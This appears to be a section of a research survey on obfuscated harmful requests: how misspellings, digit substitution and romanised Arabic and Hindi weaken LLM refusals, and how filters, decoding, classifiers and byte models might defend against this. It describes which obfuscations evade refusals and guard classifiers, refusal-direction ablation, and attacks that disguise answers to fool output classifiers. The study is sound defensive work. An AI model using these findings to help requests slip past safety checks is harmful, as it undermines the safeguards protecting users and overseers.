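Models usually didn't refuse a request in normal use, even when they had identified its meaning. Across the combinations that passed the format check, they refused 18.0% of the requests they had identified and 8.1% of the others. So knowing that a model can work out a request's meaning when asked isn't enough to predict its behaviour. In the formula from the mismatch hypothesis, P(understands) has to be the probability that the model understands the request while answering it.

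### Two patterns of refusal

Bin Safi also tested whether models refuse rewritten requests in the same way as standard ones. The method averages a model's hidden states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, all in standard writing. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the "refusal direction" r. The next step is to weaken this direction in every hidden state h while the model answers a rewritten request:

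h ← h − α⟨h, r⟩r

The constant α, which differed between models, sets the strength of the removal. If the model stops refusing, its refusal depended on this direction. The test covered only requests that the model had refused. Subtracting a random direction instead reversed none of these refusals.

| Model and form of the request | Engaged with (%) | Refusals tested | Refusals reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
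| Gemma 2 9B, Arabizi | 52 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Arabizi | 56 | 29 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Arabizi | 88 | 38 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B, digits | 90 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, digits | 88 | 46 | 0 |

Bin Safi sees two patterns. Models that read little of the rewritten text refuse through the usual mechanism, but most requests never trigger it. When a model reads the text well, its refusals depend on something the usual refusal direction doesn't capture.

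A gradual change fits the table at least as well as two separate groups do. Gemma 3 27B engaged with 88% of Arabizi requests, the same share as Llama 3.2 3B did with digits, yet Bin Safi places only the Gemma result in the first group. With only five cases, we also can't separate the effect of reading ability from that of the script, since all the Arabizi results are in one group and all the digit results are in the other.

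The second pattern depends on how well the method works on standard English, which is uncertain. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the direction reversed only 22% to 30% of refusals in standard English, so the effect was small to begin with. In Gemma 2 9B, removing it reversed 93.5% of refusals in standard English but only 25.5% with digits, according to a count based on the wording of answers. However, the figure for standard English was only 26% in another comparison, which used a neighbouring layer and a language model as judge. The evidence for a separate mechanism is therefore suggestive at best.

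### Accidental typos

Both main studies used deliberate changes. For accidental typos, the best evidence comes from David and colleagues, who compared 294 pairs of answers to clean and misspelt malicious requests. They took the requests from HarmBench, another public collection, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each request had two misspelt versions, one with a few errors near the end and one with a typo in every second word. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling didn't cause the differences.

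Typos changed 27 of 294 decisions (9.2%), 15 towards helping and 12 towards refusing. The net increase was 3 answers, or about one percentage point. Comparing attack success rates before and after the typos would show only this net increase.

*SafeStart* (2026), a study of a method for making some models cheaper to run, shows how to count such changes more carefully. Each of its 472 harmful requests went to the model before and after the modification. A classifier labelled the answers, a second classifier checked the labels, and two people who didn't know which version they were reading labelled 587 answers. The researchers then counted the changes in each direction and applied McNemar's exact test, which treats each change like a coin toss. If typos had no overall tendency to make models more or less willing to help, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would be:

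p = 2 × Σ C(27, k) / 2²⁷, summed over k from 15 to 27, ≈ 0.70

Here C(27, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 27 changes. A result this uneven would occur about 70% of the time by chance, so the comparison gives no evidence that typos make harmful answers more likely. The calculation is approximate because the same requests went to three models and each request appeared with two sets of typos. The test is also too small to rule out a modest effect.

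Heavy errors probably changed more answers than light ones. David and colleagues state that changes towards compliance were concentrated in the version with a typo in every second word, at 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. These percentages would amount to about 22 changes, but only 15 changes were towards compliance, so the percentages presumably include changes towards refusal too. If so, only about five of the 27 changes came from the version with a few errors near the end.

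In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) gave several open models harmful requests with realistic imperfections. These likewise turned some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals. The imperfections included paraphrases as well as typos, so the finding isn't about spelling alone.

Typos can also make a model too cautious about a harmless request. In an example from *E-Bench* (2024), a user asked Llama 2 7B for Google searches about coding. When "queries", "Google" and "coding" were misspelt, the model apparently missed the word "coding". It warned against offensive language and inappropriate searches, then suggested a search about improving mental health.

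### Why the results differ

The two factors in the mismatch hypothesis's formula are how often a model understands a request and how often it then fails to refuse. Both were high in Schwarz's phishing test, where the models understood nearly every request and rarely refused. In Bin Safi's test with digits, the models engaged with only 48.2% of the requests and refused more than 99% of those, so both factors were low.

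The difference in the first factor is probably due mostly to how badly the requests were misspelt. Schwarz changed one word, so the rest of the sentence still showed what the user wanted. Bin Safi replaced letters throughout the request, so the model had to recover many words at once. The commercial models were probably also better at reading misspelt text than most of the open ones, some of which have only 1 to 4 billion parameters.

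The second factor depends more on the request. The open models refused 98.0% of the AdvBench requests in standard English, so misspellings could lower that rate a lot. Nobody knows how often Schwarz's models would have refused the phishing request in standard spelling. If they would rarely have refused it, the two studies don't conflict.

Rewriting weakened refusal in Arabic and Hindi. Among Arabic requests that the models engaged with, the share they addressed without refusing rose from about 6% in Arabic script to 16% in Arabizi. For Hindi, it rose from about 6% to 21% in ITRANS. For English written with digits, it fell from 2% to 0.8%. These shares, calculated from the published averages, include harmless on-topic answers, and the models engaged with different requests in each form. Still, they suggest that refusal training can cover one kind of rewriting better than another, which an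 overall attack success rate would not show.

Other results fall between the two extremes. Wolf and colleagues made eight random character changes to each request and, unlike Schwarz, included a correctly spelt control. Unsafe answers rose from none with correct spelling to 19.5% with the changes. Aswal and Jaiswal found higher rates in two models, but their requests combined phonetic misspelling with Hindi and hypothetical framing.

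The mismatch hypothesis predicts that harmful answers are most common at intermediate levels of misspelling. These results are compatible with that prediction, because light typos had almost no net effect, random character changes had a larger effect, and digits throughout a request mostly produced off-topic answers. But the models and requests also differed, so the comparison can't confirm the prediction.

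### Larger and newer models

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. Schwarz's trials took place in August and September 2025, and the largest model in Bin Safi's study has 27 billion parameters. The studies' rates can't be applied to current chat assistants, which are much better at understanding text and may have had different safety training.

Models that are better at reading unusual spellings could give harmful answers more often. Bin Safi points out that Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study, had the highest rates of on-topic answers (14.0%) and specific harmful content (4.0%) for Arabizi. But for ITRANS, Llama 3.1 8B had higher rates than Gemma 3 27B on both measures.

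Evidence also suggests that models that read Arabizi better refuse more of the harmful requests written in it. Across the ten models, those that engaged more often with harmless Arabizi requests also refused harmful ones more often, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). Gemma 3 27B refused 74% of harmful Arabizi requests, while Qwen3 4B refused 5%. Ten models are a small sample, and Gemma 3 27B still didn't refuse about a quarter of the harmful requests.

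Schwarz argues that models that are better at recovering hidden meaning also tend to produce more harmful output, but the paper's own results are mixed. In a test with a request for spying software hidden among the letters of an ordinary text, DeepSeek recovered the request in 98% of trials and wrote code for it in 81%. GPT-4o recovered it in 86% and wrote code in only 7%, while Gemini recovered it less often, in 77%, but wrote code slightly more often, in 11%.

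## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A misspelt request can get a harmful answer only if the model works out what it means. A check on the request should therefore assess the meaning the model will act on, not the letters the user typed. Schwarz proposes a similar rule for whole systems, which is to treat decoded or transformed text as untrusted until a check has classified it again. If a filter approves a corrected copy of a message but the model answers the original, the model may find a meaning in it that the filter never assessed.

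### Normalising the message first

Converting text to standard spelling before checking it, known as normalisation, works well when a fixed rule can undo the change. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a small Polish safety classifier with a program that cleans each message first. The program replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alike letters with Latin ones, closes up spaced-out words, collapses repeated letters and restores letters that were replaced by digits. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. The researchers altered 520 requests, nearly all about crime, in six ways and counted how often an alteration changed the classifier's decision on one of its five categories of harm.

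| Alteration | Verdicts changed, no cleaning (%) | Verdicts changed, with cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated letters | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Missing accents | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Several combined | 12.4 | 7.8 |

On average, cleaning the text reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 8.7% to 3.0%. As the researchers point out, their program was reversing alterations they had made themselves, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts. None of the six alterations was a dropped letter, a swapped letter or a phonetic misspelling. A rule can turn "cl0sed" into "closed", but no simple rule turns both "pineaple" and "pynappel" into "pineapple" without damaging other words.

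*Antares-Smaug* (2026) found that a defence worked much better when its designers knew the alterations in advance. It tested attacks on models that choose between named options, which is a different task from filtering. Tricks with unusual characters succeeded 34.9% of the time against one model. A cleaning program finalised before the researchers saw these tricks reduced this to 23.7%, while one written with knowledge of them reduced it to 1.5%.

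Correcting ordinary misspellings involves guessing which word was meant. Gong and colleagues built a corrector that finds words missing from its dictionary, lists the dictionary words that are the fewest letter changes away, and picks the one that best fits the neighbouring words. It needs the context because "stupd", for example, is one letter away from both "stupid" and "stud". It correctly restored 84.0% of the words the researchers had misspelt in toxic comments and 78.6% of those in spam, compared with 71.3% and 63.9% for the best of three ready-made spell checkers.

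The benefit was smaller on real misspellings. In a set of 571 misspelt tweets, a classifier detected 68.1% of the racist ones after correction, up from 61.7%, but its overall score for sexist ones got slightly worse. Some of the "misspellings" were abbreviations, and the corrector changed "nsw", probably New South Wales, to "new". It would also miss "pair" typed for "pear", because "pair" is in the dictionary.

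### Letting the model decode the request

A language model can often correct spelling better than a rule can, and it can then answer the corrected version. Bin Safi tested this with five of the ten open models, using 50 harmful requests in each of the three rewritten forms: English with digits, Arabic in Latin letters (Arabizi) and Hindi in Latin letters (ITRANS). Each model converted the request to standard writing in the first turn and received its own conversion as the request in the second. For comparison, each model also answered the rewritten request without converting it first, and answered a correct version in standard writing. The last column of the table shows how closely the model's conversion matches the correct text, character by character, where 1 means identical.

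| Model | Form | Refused directly (%) | Refused after decoding (%) | Refused in standard writing (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | ITRANS | 34 | 86 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ITRANS | 32 | 66 | 84 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ITRANS | 56 | 78 | 98 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | ITRANS | 30 | 62 | 92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | ITRANS | 14 | 44 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Digits | 58 | 84 | 98 | 0.94 |
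| Qwen3 8B | Digits | 16 | 50 | 100 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B | Digits | 20 | 30 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Digits | 88 | 88 | 98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Digits | 74 | 42 | 98 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arabizi | 10 | 20 | 82 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabizi | 48 | 54 | 98 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arabizi | 26 | 32 | 98 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | Arabizi | 18 | 16 | 94 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arabizi | 6 | 0 | 94 | 0.62 |

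Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. Bin Safi measures the improvement as a share of the gap between the rewritten and the standard request:

gap closed = (refused after decoding − refused directly) / (refused in standard writing − refused directly)

The best result was for Gemma 3 4B with ITRANS, where refusals rose from 34% to 86%, closing 79% of the gap to 100%.

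Most of the benefit was with ITRANS, which has fixed rules. The average refusal rate across the five models rose from 33% to 67% with ITRANS, from 51% to 59% with digits, and only from 22% to 24% with Arabizi, which people spell in many ways. A change of 6 points is three requests out of 50, so the small gains and losses with Arabizi could be due to chance.

Poor decoding limits the gain because the model can't refuse a request that its own conversion has lost. For example, if a cookery assistant that declines questions about pineapple decodes "pynappel" as "panel", it will answer a harmless question about panels instead. Across the 15 combinations, better conversions went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation is still about 0.58 without the worst result, in which refusals by Llama 3.2 3B with digits fell from 74% to 42%.

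Decoding quality only partly explains how often a model refuses. Qwen3 4B's ITRANS conversions were slightly closer to the correct text than Gemma 3 4B's, but it refused only 44% of them, compared with 86% for Gemma. Counting matching characters is a crude measure of closeness, since a conversion can be 90% right and still get the most important word wrong.

Fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more harm. When models misread a harmful Arabizi word as an innocent one, they answered the innocent question. After decoding, at most 2% of any model's answers contained specific harmful content. Decoding could not have lowered this rate much, because it was at most 4% in any combination without decoding.

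Decoding a request first lets a filter check the same text that the model answers. It needs no retraining, but writing out the decoded request takes extra time and computing power. Bin Safi tested it only on harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would garble an ordinary user's question. An attacker who can make the model decode badly can defeat this defence.

### Flags for near matches

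A cheaper option is to leave the message unchanged and flag any word that resembles a risky one. Resemblance in spelling usually means a small edit distance, or few letter changes, and a program can calculate it by filling in a grid. Each cell gives the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

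The first two options delete and insert a letter. The third matches two letters, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other. Here is the grid for "pear" and "pair":

| | (start) | p | a | i | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| r | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The answer, 2, is in the bottom-right cell. One way to turn "pear" into "pair" in two edits is to replace "e" with "a" and "a" with "i". Under this rule "paer" is also two edits from "pear", although it is a much more likely typo than "pair". Gong and colleagues therefore used a version that counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit.

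A flag based on sound would match "pear" and "pair", which sound identical. Soundex, an old code for matching surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels, and replaces the remaining consonants with digits that stand for groups of similar sounds. "Pear", "pair" and "pare" all become P600, but so do "pour" and "power", so a cookery assistant with this flag would flag many ordinary recipes. Soundex can also miss real matches, such as "design" (D225) and "dezain" (D250), because it counts the silent "g". Newer codes have rules for silent letters, but any such code depends on one language's pronunciation, and none can be used to determine which "pair" the user meant.

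### What false alarms cost

Flagging harmless words is a serious problem because harmful messages are rare. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and a check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 90 harmful messages and flags 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

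The check classifies about 99% of messages correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of the messages it flags is harmful. Blocking every flagged message would stop 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught 90 harmful messages, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless messages.

The system needs a second check that can tell from the whole sentence whether "pair" is a misspelling of "pear" or part of "a pair of scissors". Another list of risky spellings could not do this. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the messages the first check flagged, it would confirm 81 of the 90 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half the final flags would then be correct, but the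 system would miss 19 harmful messages instead of 10. The second check can be slow and expensive to run because it reads only about 1% of the messages. It would help less if the same odd spellings misled both checks.

The assumed error rate of 1% is realistic. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) treats it as the standard setting for deployed monitors. Some guard models do much worse. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

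| Guard model | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 |

People judged each flag by the rules of the model that raised it, and those rules were not the same for every model. Nobody checked the messages that no model flagged, so the number of harmful messages missed is unknown.

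Another test shows that reducing false alarms can make a filter miss more harmful requests. When Wróbel and colleagues adjusted how readily Bielik Guard flagged crime, the share of user prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. But its detection rate also fell, from 70.2% to 55.7%, on the 520 mostly crime-related requests that Górski and colleagues also used.

Those 520 requests are almost all harmful, which makes them a poor basis for choosing a threshold. When Górski and colleagues tuned their classifier on part of the set, it then flagged every harmless text as crime. They conclude that an operator has to test a guard on messages with the same share of harmful ones as it will receive in use.

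### Classifiers that read the request and the answer

A classifier built on a language model doesn't necessarily judge by meaning. Górski and colleagues compared theirs with a simple program that counted words and short strings of letters. On familiar material, the simple program scored 0.868 out of 1 and the language model 0.911. On the 520 unfamiliar requests, they scored 0.462 and 0.496. Much of what the language model had learned could apparently also be learned from vocabulary alone.

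Checking the answer avoids part of the problem. A model that understands "pynappel" will probably write "pineapple" in its answer, which even a word list could catch. Attackers have responded by getting models to disguise their answers too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's output classifier, which checked answers without the request, classified some disguised answers as harmless. Anthropic therefore developed an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first, then repeatedly checks the request and answer together as the model writes.

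Disguise makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. If the attacker misspelt only a few words and the model answered normally, accuracy would probably fall much less, but the answer would also be easier to check.

Anthropic's first published classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later set-ups. They paid testers to look for ways to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a method as high-risk if it worked on more than five of eight target questions.

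| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk discoveries | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The last system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be marked for refusal, some of them justifiably. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses hidden states the main model has already computed. It tends to make different mistakes from the separate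 classifier, so the pair comes closer to the independence assumed in the calculation above.

The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for better safety. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about two high-risk discoveries, so finding only one is not strong evidence of an improvement. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found attacks on the system in the third row that worked for all the target questions.

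OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. A topic check may still work fairly well when one word is misspelt, because the other words usually indicate the subject too.

Neither company reports a clear result for misspelt requests. Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers, and its testers could try any spelling, but the main results combine every kind of attack and cover only a narrow set of extremely dangerous subjects. Most harmful requests concern other subjects, such as fraud, for which a company may use weaker checks.

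### Training on more spellings

Developers can also train a filter on misspelt examples. Górski and colleagues added typos, digits, look-alike letters and altered accents to training texts. In early runs, this raised their chosen model's average score on the 520 requests from 0.601 to 0.611, but lowered another model's from 0.282 to 0.269. Such training can conflict with normalisation. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, cleaning the training data removes the altered examples a detector needs to learn from. The paper recommends training on the raw text and cleaning messages only when the detector is in use.

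For the main model, the best evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, whose extra training nearly eliminated unsafe answers to requests with random character changes. Aswal and Jaiswal's retraining of the later layers of Llama 3 also helped. Bin Safi argues that more refusal training won't address the main problem if, in normal use, a model doesn't work out what a request means. These views are compatible because extra refusal training should help a model that understands a request but doesn't refuse it, while a model that misses the meaning mostly gives off-topic answers. Decoding the request first may help the second kind of model recognise what it should refuse.

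### Would reading bytes help?

For a model that reads bytes instead of tokens, "pineaple" is "pineapple" with one byte missing. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep whole words tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those with smaller units, which split misspelt words more consistently.

Byte models have been slow because they process long sequences. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced the computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where the prediction is uncertain, so easily predicted stretches form long patches. The 8-billion-parameter version of Byte Latent Transformer averaged 61.1% on seven general tests, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, according to *Toward LLMs That Understand Misspellings*, a summary of the work. It also handled misspelt input better.

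The most striking result is a score of 99.9% on a spelling test, against 1.1% for Llama 3 8B. That low score is probably due largely to the form of the test, because Hiraoka and Inui found that Llama 3 8B could spell 94.4% of single tokens correctly.

Wolf and colleagues weakened refusal by splitting identical text into different tokens. Byte models would remove this weakness, because a given text has only one sequence of bytes. They might also refuse misspelt and correctly spelt requests more consistently, if "pineaple" and "pineapple" led to more similar hidden states. But Wolf and colleagues also found that a model can interpret two versions of a request the same way and still refuse only one. A byte model might even answer more misspelt harmful requests, because it could understand more of them. Using bytes also wouldn't show a model that "pair" should be "pear".

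Nobody appears to have published a test of whether byte models refuse misspelt harmful requests, but such a test has become easier to run. *Bolmo* (2025) describes how to convert existing token-based models into byte models, and its versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters perform about as well as leading token-based models of the same size. Once researchers have converted a base model, they can convert its instruction-trained version without further training. They could then give the same misspelt requests to the instruction-trained model before and after conversion and compare how often it refuses.

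### People who spell differently

Most people who misspell words are not trying to evade a filter. Writers with dyslexia may spell words by sound, people writing in a second language may use the spelling rules of their first, and dialect speakers may write words as they say them. A filter that reacts to odd spelling would flag harmless messages from these groups more often than those from other people.

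Direct evidence on dyslexia is hard to find, and results from artificially altered text vary. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the Russian guard model, flagged far more harmless requests when random symbols disrupted the spelling. At its error rates, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have about one wrongly flagged every three days with standard spelling, and about two or three every day with the altered spelling. But random symbols look very different from dyslexic spelling.

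Bielik Guard mostly erred in the other direction, by missing harmful content. Wróbel and colleagues altered its test messages in 15 ways, including changes to letters, accents, capitals and spacing. The rate of wrong flags, counted across its five categories, rose from 3.2% to 3.8%, while the share of harmful content it missed doubled from 19% to 38%. These misses can also hurt the writer, because the designers intend the system to respond to signs of self-harm with details of a crisis line, and someone whose message it misses won't get them.

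The evidence on dialect is stronger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training examples. They called a tweet offensive less often when they knew its likely dialect. Dialect involves vocabulary and grammar as well as spelling, so the study doesn't show how much harm a spelling check alone would do.

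Sabadin and colleagues also tested whether five open systems could tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people normally type it.

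Making a filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms for these writers but leave them less protected from abuse in their dialect or language. Sabadin and colleagues recommend measuring both false alarms and missed abuse for each group, and publishing the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. A low false-alarm rate alone can be misleading, because a filter that can't process a group's writing may rarely flag it.
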